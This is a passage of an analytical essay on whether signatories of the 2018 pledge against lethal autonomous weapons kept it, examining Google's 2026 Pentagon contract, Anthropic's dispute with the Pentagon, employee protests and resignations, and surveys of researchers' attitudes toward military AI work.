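Musk's conduct is the hardest to reconcile with the pledge. The July 2025 contract, worth up to $200 million, was for xAI's general models, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the department would put xAI's chatbot Grok on its networks. A Pentagon contest bears more directly on the pledge. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were competing for a $100 million prize to develop software that turns spoken commands into orders for a swarm of autonomous drones. A human would give the command, so whether the result is a lethal autonomous weapon depends on what the drones then decide for themselves. Still, someone who had pledged not to help develop such weapons would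 normally avoid the contest or explain where the human decision comes in.

Suleyman's connection to weapons is less direct. His employer, Microsoft, has sold technology to armed forces for decades, but the models it offers them have come largely from its partner OpenAI. In April 2025 an employee interrupted his speech at Microsoft's fiftieth anniversary to accuse the company of selling AI weapons to the Israeli military. He thanked her for her protest and said he heard her.

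### Russell and Bengio in February 2026

Turner also criticises Russell and Bengio, although he doesn't accuse either of working on weapons. On 25 February 2026 he was in Paris at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose steering committee Russell chairs. The Pentagon had given Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, two days to drop its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Turner asked Bengio and Russell to publicly support the company, hoping their statements would also strengthen Google's resolve.

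According to Turner, Bengio told him to send an email, and Bengio's office replied that they would not make a statement and gave no reason. Russell agreed to try, and to have the association's members vote on a statement of their own. On stage that day he called the Pentagon's behaviour an "extortion racket", but said it was up to the other companies whether to take the same stand. Mark Nitzberg, the association's interim director, told the audience that members would be polled. The poll never took place, and the association issued no statement.

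Neither Russell nor Bengio had a chance to give his side in Turner's essay. The closest thing to an explanation comes second-hand from Nitzberg, who first told Turner in messages that there was little time before the deadline, and later that Anthropic had already announced it would not give way. Turner finds the second reason unconvincing, since Google did not sign for another two months. But the pledge did not oblige anyone to comment on other people's contracts, and Russell had condemned the Pentagon in front of a full hall. It is fair, though, to ask him about the poll, because some people may have paid a membership fee to vote in it, as Turner did.

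### Does building a general model count as support?

The dispute about Hassabis, Legg and Dean is over what the pledge means by "support". None of them is known to have designed a weapon. They helped build Gemini, a general-purpose model, and their employer then agreed to let the US military use it for classified work, on terms that did not firmly exclude autonomous weapons.

Turner argues that this breaks the pledge. He writes that the military wants AI for lethal autonomous weapons and that in 2026 it asked for more money for autonomous weapons than for the Marine Corps. Google has given up its power to restrict how the military uses Gemini. Turner concludes that a signatory who knows both things and keeps improving Gemini is supporting the weapons' development. Google cannot see what happens on classified networks, but Turner thinks this makes no difference because "a blindfold does not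 absolve responsibility".

He sees three honest options for a signatory in this position: explain publicly how staying fits the pledge, say plainly that they no longer hold to it and why, or quit. He rules out staying silent while keeping one's name on the pledge.

The most obvious reply is that his reading of "support" would apply to nearly everyone. Dean helped create TensorFlow, free machine learning software that Google released in 2015 and any army can download. Bengio's research on neural networks underlies most modern AI, including any used in weapons. If any contribution to a useful general technology counts, signatories could have been sure of keeping the pledge only by leaving the field the day they signed, and nobody in 2018 understood the pledge that way.

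Turner can answer that Google's contract differs from a free download. Google knows who the customer is, has been told what it wants, and negotiated over the limits but settled for weak ones. He can also point to the pledge's wording. The signatories promised not to "participate in" developing the weapons and, separately, not to "support" it, so "support" must cover some people who do not work on the weapons themselves, most naturally a supplier who knowingly provides an important part.

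Nobody outside the classified networks knows whether Gemini is such a part. Most military uses of a language model, such as summarising documents or writing code, have nothing to do with autonomous weapons. Turner himself reports that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. A Pentagon directive also gives some assurance, since it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. However, it does not require a human decision on each attack, which is what the signatories cared about, and a defence secretary can rewrite it.

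A signatory might also say that leaving would change nothing. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, on AI for classified networks. This is a good argument that quitting would have little effect, but it has little bearing on whether signatories kept their promise, because the pledge was not conditional on what other suppliers did.

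Hassabis has offered a different defence, that it is better to have a seat at the table. Turner says Hassabis came to distrust formal oversight boards after Google refused DeepMind a semi-independent one, and that he now relies on trust between people who take part in the decisions. Turner replies that Hassabis was at the table for every contract and that the classified contract contains no binding limits. This is fair evidence that his presence achieved little in that case, though outsiders can't see which contracts he may have helped to prevent.

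None of the three broke the pledge on the narrowest reading of "support". On Turner's reading all of them did, as did other signatories he names in Google's AI teams, such as Raia Hadsell and Jay Yagnik. The pledge's wording doesn't settle which reading is right. Turner's demand for an explanation is much easier to defend than his conclusion that they broke the pledge, because the demand is justified on either reading. When someone signs in public and their employer then sells a model to an army without firm limits, the public can reasonably expect them to explain how the two fit together. Hassabis has at least argued for working with governments. According to Turner, though, he also told staff that Google's AI principles had not changed, a year after he co-wrote the post that removed their ban on weapons.

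### Jeff Dean's departure

Dean came closer than any other Google executive to acting on his signature. Early in 2026 he publicly reaffirmed his opposition to autonomous weapons, and in March he signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Turner, who had lunch with him that month, hoped Dean would threaten to resign if Google signed the contract. Turner won't reveal what Dean said, but he infers from the weak contract that Dean made no such threat. The contract is thin evidence of that, because the chief executive could have ignored a threat.

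Dean stayed at Google when news of the Pentagon contract broke in late April. On 5 August Google announced that he was leaving after 27 years to start a company, Discovery Loop, with his longtime colleagues Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. Turner added a note to his essay saying that Dean had now honoured his pledge, but acknowledged that no public information linked the departure to the contract.

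The public evidence suggests other motives. In the memo, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote that Dean wanted to try something new. Dean's own announcement, much of which Jacobs reprints in *Jeff Dean on Launching Discovery Loop*, is about automating the cycle of experiments in machine learning, science and engineering. Two days after the news broke, Dean spoke at Stanford about how a small team can concentrate on one goal without the coordination a large organisation needs, according to Huxiu's *Jeff Dean离开Google后首亮相* (2026), a Chinese report. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that Google's models were delayed and that it was losing several of its top researchers to rivals.

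Dean also did not break with Google. Its parent company, Alphabet, invested in Discovery Loop's first funding round, which had reached $1.2 billion by December, according to The Korea Daily's *Discovery Loop* (2026). Google is also the new company's cloud provider, and the two plan to work together on systems for machine learning. Someone who thought that helping Google develop AI amounted to supporting autonomous weapons would find that arrangement hard to accept. A founder could object to one Google contract and still accept Alphabet's investment, but Dean has not said this is his position.

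Dean's motive matters less for judging whether he complied than for what we can learn from the episode about pledges. A person can keep a promise for unrelated reasons, and he no longer works for a company that sells AI to the military on these terms. But if staying breached the pledge, he was in breach for about a hundred days, and leaving did not undo that. Otherwise, the pledge did not require him to leave. Either way, he left after the contract was signed, when he could no longer threaten to resign to prevent it.

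Axios reports that several other Google employees did publicly give the contract as their reason. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) recounts that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned in October and gave its military contracts as her reason.

### The robot makers' promise

In October 2022 six robotics companies (Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree) published a promise not to arm their general-purpose robots or support others in doing so, and to review customers' planned uses "when possible". This was in some ways stricter than the 2018 pledge, because it covered any weapon, including one that a human aims and fires, and dealt with customers explicitly. The companies added that they did not object to the existing technologies that governments use for defence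 and policing.

Ghost Robotics, an American company that sells robot dogs to the military, did not sign. A year earlier, it had shown one with a rifle on its back at an army trade fair. Most of the companies that promised not to arm their robots did not depend on selling to armies.

Unitree had the least control over its products of any signatory, because it sells cheap robot dogs to the general public. Its Go1 model cost about $2,700. In August 2022, two months before the promise, a Russian arms fair featured a robot dog with a grenade launcher that looked like a Go1 under a black cover. After the promise, in September 2023, US Marines in California test-fired a rocket launcher from the back of a robot that the specialist press identified as a Go1. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog, which observers recognised as a Unitree machine, firing a rifle during an exercise with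 Cambodia.

Unitree has said that it does not sell to the Chinese military. That may well be true, since an army can buy the robots from a dealer like anyone else. If so, the company has not armed a robot itself, but it is unclear how hard it tried to stop others from doing so. Reviewing customers is realistic for a company like Boston Dynamics, which sells expensive machines mainly to businesses and forbids arming them in its terms of sale, but close to impossible for a product that people order online. China's army also has other suppliers. In November 2024, a state-owned arms maker displayed its own four-legged "robot wolves", armed with rifles, at the Zhuhai air show.

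## A comparison: Google employee protests in 2018 and 2026

Google employees have organised several times since 2018 against the company's military contracts. The company gave in to them in 2018 but not in 2026, with Sundar Pichai as chief executive both times. Unlike the Göttingen physicists, few of the employees who signed letters promised to refuse any work themselves. They asked Google to abstain, and a company's promise covers all its employees, including those who disagree with it.

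### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. The Pentagon wanted software that would pick out people, vehicles and buildings in the footage. Google joined that autumn as a subcontractor and helped the military use TensorFlow. The contract was worth about $9 million, a small sum for Google, though leaked emails later showed that its sales staff hoped for much more.

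Most Google employees learned early in 2018 that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. By April more than 3,000 had signed a letter to Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Google answered that the software only flagged images for a person to review and was for non-offensive uses. The signatories thought the military could easily find other uses for the software once it had it. About 4,000 employees eventually signed, and about a dozen resigned.

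Nine engineers in the cloud division went further and refused to build an "air gap", which keeps one customer's data on machines cut off from everyone else's. Google needed the feature to win sensitive government contracts. Bloomberg reported that managers postponed it, although other engineers could have built it.

On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired the following March. According to Gizmodo, she said the backlash had been terrible for the company. This is unusually direct evidence of a protest's effect, because the executive who announced the decision gave the protest as a reason.

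Other companies, notably Palantir, continued the work, and the Pentagon got its software. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command said Maven had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The protest changed Google's conduct, but there is no sign that it kept the military from getting anything it wanted.

### From the AI principles to their revision

A week after Greene's announcement, Pichai published AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The employees now had a written promise, though they had asked for a broader one.

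In October 2018 Google withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have, so the principles may have been only part of the reason. In 2021 Google and Amazon took on Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. In December 2022 Google won a share of the Pentagon contract that had replaced the one it withdrew from in 2018. Neither contract clearly broke the principles, because providing cloud computing is different from designing a weapon.

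In April 2024 employees held sit-ins against Nimbus at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Google fired 28 people the next day and about 20 more within a week. The company said they had taken over office space and stopped colleagues from working. The organisers said some of those fired had done nothing disruptive. Pichai told staff the office was not a place to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics.

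A month later there was a quieter protest at DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014 after promising its founders that the military would not use its technology. Nearly 200 staff signed a letter, obtained by TIME, calling on Google to drop its contracts with military organisations. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* dates the letter to 16 May 2024 and puts the signatories at about 5 per cent of the staff. According to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*, they also asked for a review of how military clients used DeepMind's technology and for a new governance body, but Google had taken no decisive action on either request.

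On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of AI applications it would not pursue, six years and eight months after the 2018 protest had won that promise. The new wording said Google would proceed where the likely benefits substantially outweighed the foreseeable risks. Hassabis and a colleague justified the change by citing the need to work with democratic governments and the global competition for leadership in AI.

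### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

From July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. That language lets the government use an AI model for any purpose the law allows. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which relies on the court's opinion, describes the dispute that followed between Anthropic and the department. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until the 27th to accept the new language. Amodei refused on the 26th.

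The Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in either prohibited use but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. On this view, Congress and the courts set the limits on what an army may do, and a supplier that adds its own limits could withdraw a tool in the middle of an operation. Amodei replied that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI could do.

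On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that the use of Claude in the department's systems posed a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on their customers' systems. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Hegseth had at first said that military contractors must stop using Claude altogether, which would have taken away many of Anthropic's large customers, but he later limited the ban to their Pentagon work.

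Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws, and the courts disagreed. A federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority reasoned that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

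On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company argued the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. Anthropic also argued that he had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The request was still open on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

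### OpenAI's deal

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. It had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits and said its contract protected them, but some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that the deal led to dissent among OpenAI's staff, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and the resignation of at least one senior employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for what he called a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

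### Turner's campaign inside Google

Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, began his campaign with a different aim. After federal immigration officers shot two people dead in Minneapolis in January 2026, he wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to their agencies. He judged that the company would ignore another petition and would not much care if a hundred research engineers quit. He thought it might care about ten people it could not replace, or even one, and he settled on Jeff Dean.

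When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, Turner began trying to stop a similar deal at Google. On 26 February he urged colleagues in a DeepMind discussion channel to stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 of them reacted with a heart. Turner understood that Google discouraged organising through large internal channels, so he noted who had responded and wrote to them privately. Within a day or two, about 250 people at DeepMind and Google Research had signed a petition asking Dean to act on their behalf.

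In March a non-profit called Protect Democracy drafted a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit, for AI professionals at rival companies to sign. The signatories argued as experts that Anthropic's technical and policy concerns were legitimate. Dean signed, as did eighteen people from DeepMind, eight of them because Turner had asked. Turner also sent several memos urging Google's lawyers to file a brief in the company's name. He warned that if the threat against Anthropic stood, the government could use the same threat against Google in every later negotiation. Microsoft filed a brief, but Google did not.

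Senior managers kept assuring Turner that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. He wrote a memo explaining why he thought they would sign one. Google had complied with the government when less was at stake, it held many government contracts, and it was fighting Justice Department antitrust cases. On 1 April he sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a review body. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, and Turner never heard what they thought.

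Turner can't know what executives discussed without him, but his prediction about the deal was right.

### Google's deal and the employees' letter

News of Google's agreement broke on 27 April. The weekend before, as rumours spread, about 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to turn down classified work. IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* reports that more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed openly, and that the signatories believed rejecting "any classified workloads" was the only way to keep Google from becoming associated with harm. Turner signed, although he thought a ban on all classified work drew the line in the wrong place.

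The agreement allows the military to use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". It describes mass surveillance at home, and autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight, as things that the technology "is not intended for" and "should not be used for". Legal experts told Fortune that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, added that Google has to adjust Gemini's safeguards if they stop the government from doing something lawful. As far as he could tell, OpenAI's contract lacked that clause and gave some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, but he cautioned that less of OpenAI's contract was known than of Google's.

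Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. Managers reassured employees that the Pentagon would get only API access, meaning its systems would send requests to Gemini and receive answers. Turner thinks this reassurance is misleading, because the model would probably run on servers inside the military's own network, where Google could not see the requests. A DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune anonymously was more worried about the precedent for more capable systems than about the present, since models like Gemini are too large and slow to run on a drone.

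Google never announced the agreement internally. A week after the news broke, the researcher told Fortune that many colleagues still did not know about it, and that the letter had about a thousand signatures.

### Resignations and the union

When Turner published his essay in July, he had not taken another job. He knew of only one other person who had resigned over the contract, René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for the security of Android, Google's phone software. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) takes its headline from Mayrhofer's explanation for resigning. Dean left in August without giving the contract as a reason.

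Two more DeepMind employees, the researcher Andreas Kirsch and the engineer Sofia Liguori, resigned publicly in October. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak for it to deploy AI responsibly in classified settings, according to the Chinese news site Guancha. He said that Google appeared to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses and little knowledge of them. Liguori had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently. The day after news of the April agreement, she used sick leave and holiday to stop working, according to Biddle. She objected to Google's contracts with Israel as well as those with the United States. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes a BBC report that other DeepMind employees were leaving.

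Employees in London also tried to gain a formal say through a union. In a vote by Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind, 98 per cent backed a bid for recognition. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, notes that only members could vote, so the figure does not show how much support the union has across the laboratory. Their demands include that Google restore its 2018 promise on weapons. On 20 May, Google declined to recognise the union and its partner, Unite, but agreed to talks through a public mediator, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

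The talks failed. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) cites a union official who said management had treated the talks as a box-ticking exercise, and a Google spokesman who said the company had listened to both supporters and opponents in good faith. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reports that by 1 December employees expected to vote soon, and that the union would represent 1,200 staff.

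### The protests side by side

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 85,000 employees in the spring of 2018 and about 190,000 at the start of 2026. The shares of employees in the table are based on these totals.

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work that staff opposed | Software for analysing drone video | Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose |
| Signatures | About 4,000 | About 600 before the news broke, about 1,000 a week later |
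| Share of staff | Just under 5 per cent | 0.3 to 0.5 per cent |
| Resignations over the work | About a dozen | Four public ones by late October, with others leaving |
| Rival suppliers | Willing to take over the work | xAI and OpenAI had already signed |
| Government pressure | Public criticism | A deadline for new terms, and Anthropic's designation as a risk |
| Internal channels | Company-wide mailing lists and an internal social network | Many lists closed; organisers wrote to people privately |
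| Time to organise | About three months between the first press reports and the decision | Two months of rumours, then a few days |
| Outcome | Google let the contract lapse and ruled out AI for weapons | Google signed and has kept the contract |

Too few employees resigned in either year to directly hurt a company of Google's size. The fall in signatures is much more striking, since the share of staff who signed was at least nine times larger in 2018. That fall could have contributed to the different outcome, or it could have resulted from some of the same changes that made Google's managers less willing to listen.

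### Why the results differed

The availability of other suppliers cannot by itself explain why Google left Maven in 2018 but did not refuse the Pentagon in 2026, because the Pentagon had other suppliers both times. In 2026, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to similar terms, and by 1 May the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight companies, so a refusal by Google would not have deprived the military of a capable model. Google probably had more to lose by refusing than it had in 2018. Maven was a small side project, whereas Gemini is central to Google's business and its main competitors were already selling their models to the Pentagon.

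Laura Nolan, a former Google engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened tech workers' bargaining power, and that companies hope AI will replace engineers. This probably applies to much of Google's workforce, but it doesn't fit AI researchers well, because companies compete hard to hire them. The union supporters who spoke to Steinhorn said that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and that its managers worry about people leaving. These supporters have an interest in emphasising their leverage, but the investment in Dean's new company suggests that leading researchers have little reason to worry about finding work.

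Laura Nolan also said that Google learned from Maven to make organising harder. It shut down many internal mailing lists and the internal social network, so an employee who opposes a contract can no longer easily reach thousands of colleagues. Turner's 250 signatures in a day or two show that private messages can still work within one division, but they are a poor way to reach the whole company. Many employees didn't know there was a deal to protest against, and the secrecy of classified contracts would contribute to this even if Google restored the mailing lists.

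Employees had more reason to fear their employer after the 2024 firings. Liguori told the BBC that people at Google felt watched and were afraid for their careers. DeepMind's employment contract also barred staff for life from making negative statements about the company, but Liguori spoke anyway. The dozens of people Google fired had held sit-ins. There is no report that it fired anyone for signing the 2026 letter, but employees could not be sure before they signed that they would keep their jobs.

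Google also had reason to be afraid. In 2018 officials criticised it for leaving Maven but did not punish it. By April 2026 it had watched the government label Anthropic a security risk within a week of that company's refusal. Google had far more to lose, with its antitrust cases, government contracts and cloud customers who also worked for the Pentagon. Still, Google had removed its promise on weapons in February 2025, a year before the threat to Anthropic. Fear of a similar penalty may have affected the terms and timing of the deal, but Google's leaders had already decided they wanted more military work.

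The protesters' demands had also grown. In 2018, Google could meet many of the letter's demands by letting one small contract expire. In 2026, the signatories wanted Google to turn down every classified project, which even Turner thought was too much.

### Why two cases cannot settle it

Between 2018 and 2026, every one of these conditions changed in a way that made it harder for staff to win. Even if there are only five candidate explanations (entrenched rivals, a weaker job market, tighter communications, fear of the employer, and fear of the government), any one or any combination of them could have caused the defeat, which makes 31 possibilities. Each is consistent with a win in 2018 and a loss in 2026, so the two results cannot rule any of them out. To isolate the effect of the job market, for example, one would need a protest at Google in which jobs were scarce but the other four conditions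 were as they had been in 2018.

Two other episodes help a little, though neither is close to a controlled test. The Nimbus protests failed in 2024, when no American official was threatening to blacklist a company for refusing military terms, so employee protests can fail without that threat. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026 even though it faced the threat directly and knew that rivals would supply the Pentagon, so these two pressures do not force every company to sign. But the Nimbus contract was with a foreign government and had years left to run, and few employees protested. Anthropic's chief executive led its refusal, whereas Google's employees had to persuade theirs.

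Maven may also be the unusual case. In 2018 Google's leaders were new to selling AI to the military, the contract was worth little, and they had no settled policy to defend. The protest may have succeeded partly because it came before the company had committed itself to such work.

### What the protests changed short of stopping the deal

The 2018 protest still affected Google's dealings with the Pentagon eight years later. On 18 March 2026 *The New York Times* reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after employees objected. A former official told the newspaper that the brief supporting Anthropic had added to this concern, and that some people in the administration feared Google might back out again even if it agreed to broad use. Turner therefore believes his work on the brief made the Pentagon more hesitant.

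It is hard to say how much the hesitation mattered. Google signed two months after OpenAI, but some of that delay may have come from ordinary bargaining. The doubts could also have worked against the protesters, because a supplier with a reputation for backing out has a reason to offer more. The contract Google signed gives the Pentagon more freedom than OpenAI's appears to, but nobody outside the negotiations knows whether Google's reputation is the reason.

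Google's withdrawal from bidding for the drone contract is better evidence of restraint, since an ethics review led to it. Turner, who has reason to criticise the company, takes it as a sign that the review process can stop some projects. The review could work there because the product was recognisable as part of a weapon. Reviewers have much less to examine when the Pentagon buys a general model and does not have to reveal what it is for. A company that drops out of the drone bid but signs the classified contract may end up contributing to similar weapons without knowing it.

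Liguori's resignation had a more practical result. She published the lifelong ban on criticism in DeepMind's employment contract, and Steinhorn reports that the company is now considering amending it, including for people who have already signed. Current employees also told her that the bad publicity may have made managers more cautious in dealing with the union.

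## Surveys and experiments: what researchers say, and whether promises bind

By late October 2026, four Google employees had publicly resigned over the company's classified contract with the Pentagon, far fewer than one would have expected from surveys of AI researchers.

### Surveys about military work

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues found in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that machine-learning researchers strongly dislike the idea of building autonomous weapons. In autumn 2019 they emailed 3,030 people who had published at the field's two leading conferences, and 524 of them (17 per cent) answered at least some of the questions. Each respondent saw two randomly chosen military uses of AI out of three. For each, they rated how strongly they would support or oppose other researchers in their country working on it, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

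| Military use | Average rating | Strongly opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58 per cent |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20 per cent |
| Logistics | +0.5 | 6 per cent |

Respondents who opposed a use then chose what they would do if their own organisation took it up. Of those who opposed autonomous weapons, 75 per cent said they would avoid working on the project, and fewer than 1 per cent said they would do nothing. Opponents who said they would resign or threaten to made up 31 per cent of all respondents, and those who said they would speak out to the media or online made up 25 per cent.

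The 31 per cent figure probably overstates how many would leave. It combines resigning with threatening to resign, which is a much smaller sacrifice. People who replied were also more likely to work at universities than people who didn't, and a professor whose university will never build a weapon risks nothing by promising to quit if it does. If nobody who ignored the email would have resigned or threatened to, the share among all 3,030 would be about 5 per cent. That assumption is extreme, but even 5 per cent of a large laboratory's researchers would be a serious loss.

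People in industry gave milder answers to a different question. Aiken, Kagan and Page emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies in spring 2020 for *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (2020), but only 160 replied. Of these, 38 per cent felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department, nearly 40 per cent were neutral and under a quarter felt negative.

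Aiken and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they randomly gave each respondent a description of a contract that their employer might bid for. Eighteen of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief were willing to work on it, but only eight of the 19 who read about augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers were. When respondents chose what they would do about the bid, resigning or threatening to resign was among the three least popular actions, along with public protest and speaking out publicly. This suggests that few people in industry see military work in itself as a reason to leave. It doesn't contradict what Zhang and colleagues found, because a headset is very different from a weapon that picks its own targets.

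Only 17 per cent of the same respondents always knew who was paying for the projects they worked on. An employee of a large company could therefore unknowingly break a pledge to refuse a particular funder's money, such as the Star Wars boycott.

The 4 per cent response rate makes all these percentages doubtful, since people who care about the subject may be more likely to reply. The rate may have been even lower, because the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which published the survey, later reported 164 replies and a rate of 1.4 per cent. CSET compares the survey with one conducted in 2021 by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with many military clients. RAND had 1,178 replies from software engineers, a response rate of 1.1 per cent. Of the engineers, 71 per cent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force without human supervision,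 though most were comfortable with many other military uses. All three surveys found that the use matters, and because their samples are unrepresentative in different ways, this shared finding is more reliable than any single percentage.

### Surveys about AI itself

Recent surveys have asked researchers more about the pace of AI than about weapons. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked researchers whether AI should advance faster or slower than its current pace over the next five years. According to The Decoder, 15.6 per cent wanted much faster progress, three times as many as wanted much slower progress. About a third wanted it at least somewhat slower. Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) that by November 2026 more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier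 AI. Opinion has probably moved, since AI became far more capable in those three years, but the two surveys asked different people different questions, so comparing them doesn't measure how much it moved.

The wording of a question can also affect how worried researchers appear. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that 78 per cent of 111 experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A team at University College London instead asked over 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and concluded that most were not preoccupied with an existential threat (*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Responsible AI UK). People may sincerely agree with a concern they would never have raised, and such people seem unlikely to give up a job over it.

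Researchers tend to reject permanent abstention when asked about it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey of about 250 AI researchers on building AI that has experiences of its own, such as pain. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average rating was −0.70 for the statement that developers should never build such AI, −0.91 for a government ban, and +0.79 for adopting safeguards now. This danger differs from weapons or loss of control, but the results fit the biologists' history, in which temporary halts and precautions attracted more support than giving up a line of work.

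Surveys of people inside AI companies are scarcer and weaker. A private firm, Movchan Agency, published one on its blog in October 2026. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82 per cent of the AI workers surveyed had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why they stayed silent, 42 per cent chose fear of an industry blacklist and 40 per cent chose fear of losing shares in the company. In the same survey, 72 per cent said they would support some form of pause in AI capability work. An agency's survey may have attracted people with grievances, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. Still, it is the only survey here that covers both what workers want and whether they have kept quiet about their concerns.

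### Saying and doing

DeepMind had roughly 4,000 staff in 2024, judging by the share who signed that year's letter against military contracts. If 31 per cent of them had resigned or threatened to when Google signed the classified contract in April 2026, that would have been more than 1,200 people. If one in ten of those had left, that would have been more than 120 departures. By late October, four people had resigned publicly, three of whom had worked at DeepMind.

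Some of this gap exists because the two situations differ. Zhang and colleagues' respondents imagined that their organisation had decided to work on autonomous weapons. Google had agreed to supply a general model, and an employee could reasonably think this was not work on autonomous weapons. Some employees may have threatened to resign in private, and others may have left without giving a reason. But these explanations would have to apply to a great many people to account for the whole gap.

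People also overestimate how well they will behave under pressure, as Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange showed in *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012). A researcher told students in Amsterdam that a sensory deprivation study had left participants panicking and hallucinating, then asked them to write a statement persuading others to join a new version. Of the 149 students, 77 per cent wrote the statement, 14 per cent refused and 9 per cent reported him to an ethics committee. When the team asked 138 other students what they would do in the same situation, only 4 per cent expected to comply and 65 per cent said they would report him.

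For those students, refusing meant an awkward moment, whereas an AI researcher who quits may lose a salary and shares. But the students had to decide within minutes with an authority in the room, and a researcher can think for weeks and talk to friends. So we can't predict from the experiment how many AI researchers would resign, but it is a good reason to discount what people say they would do.

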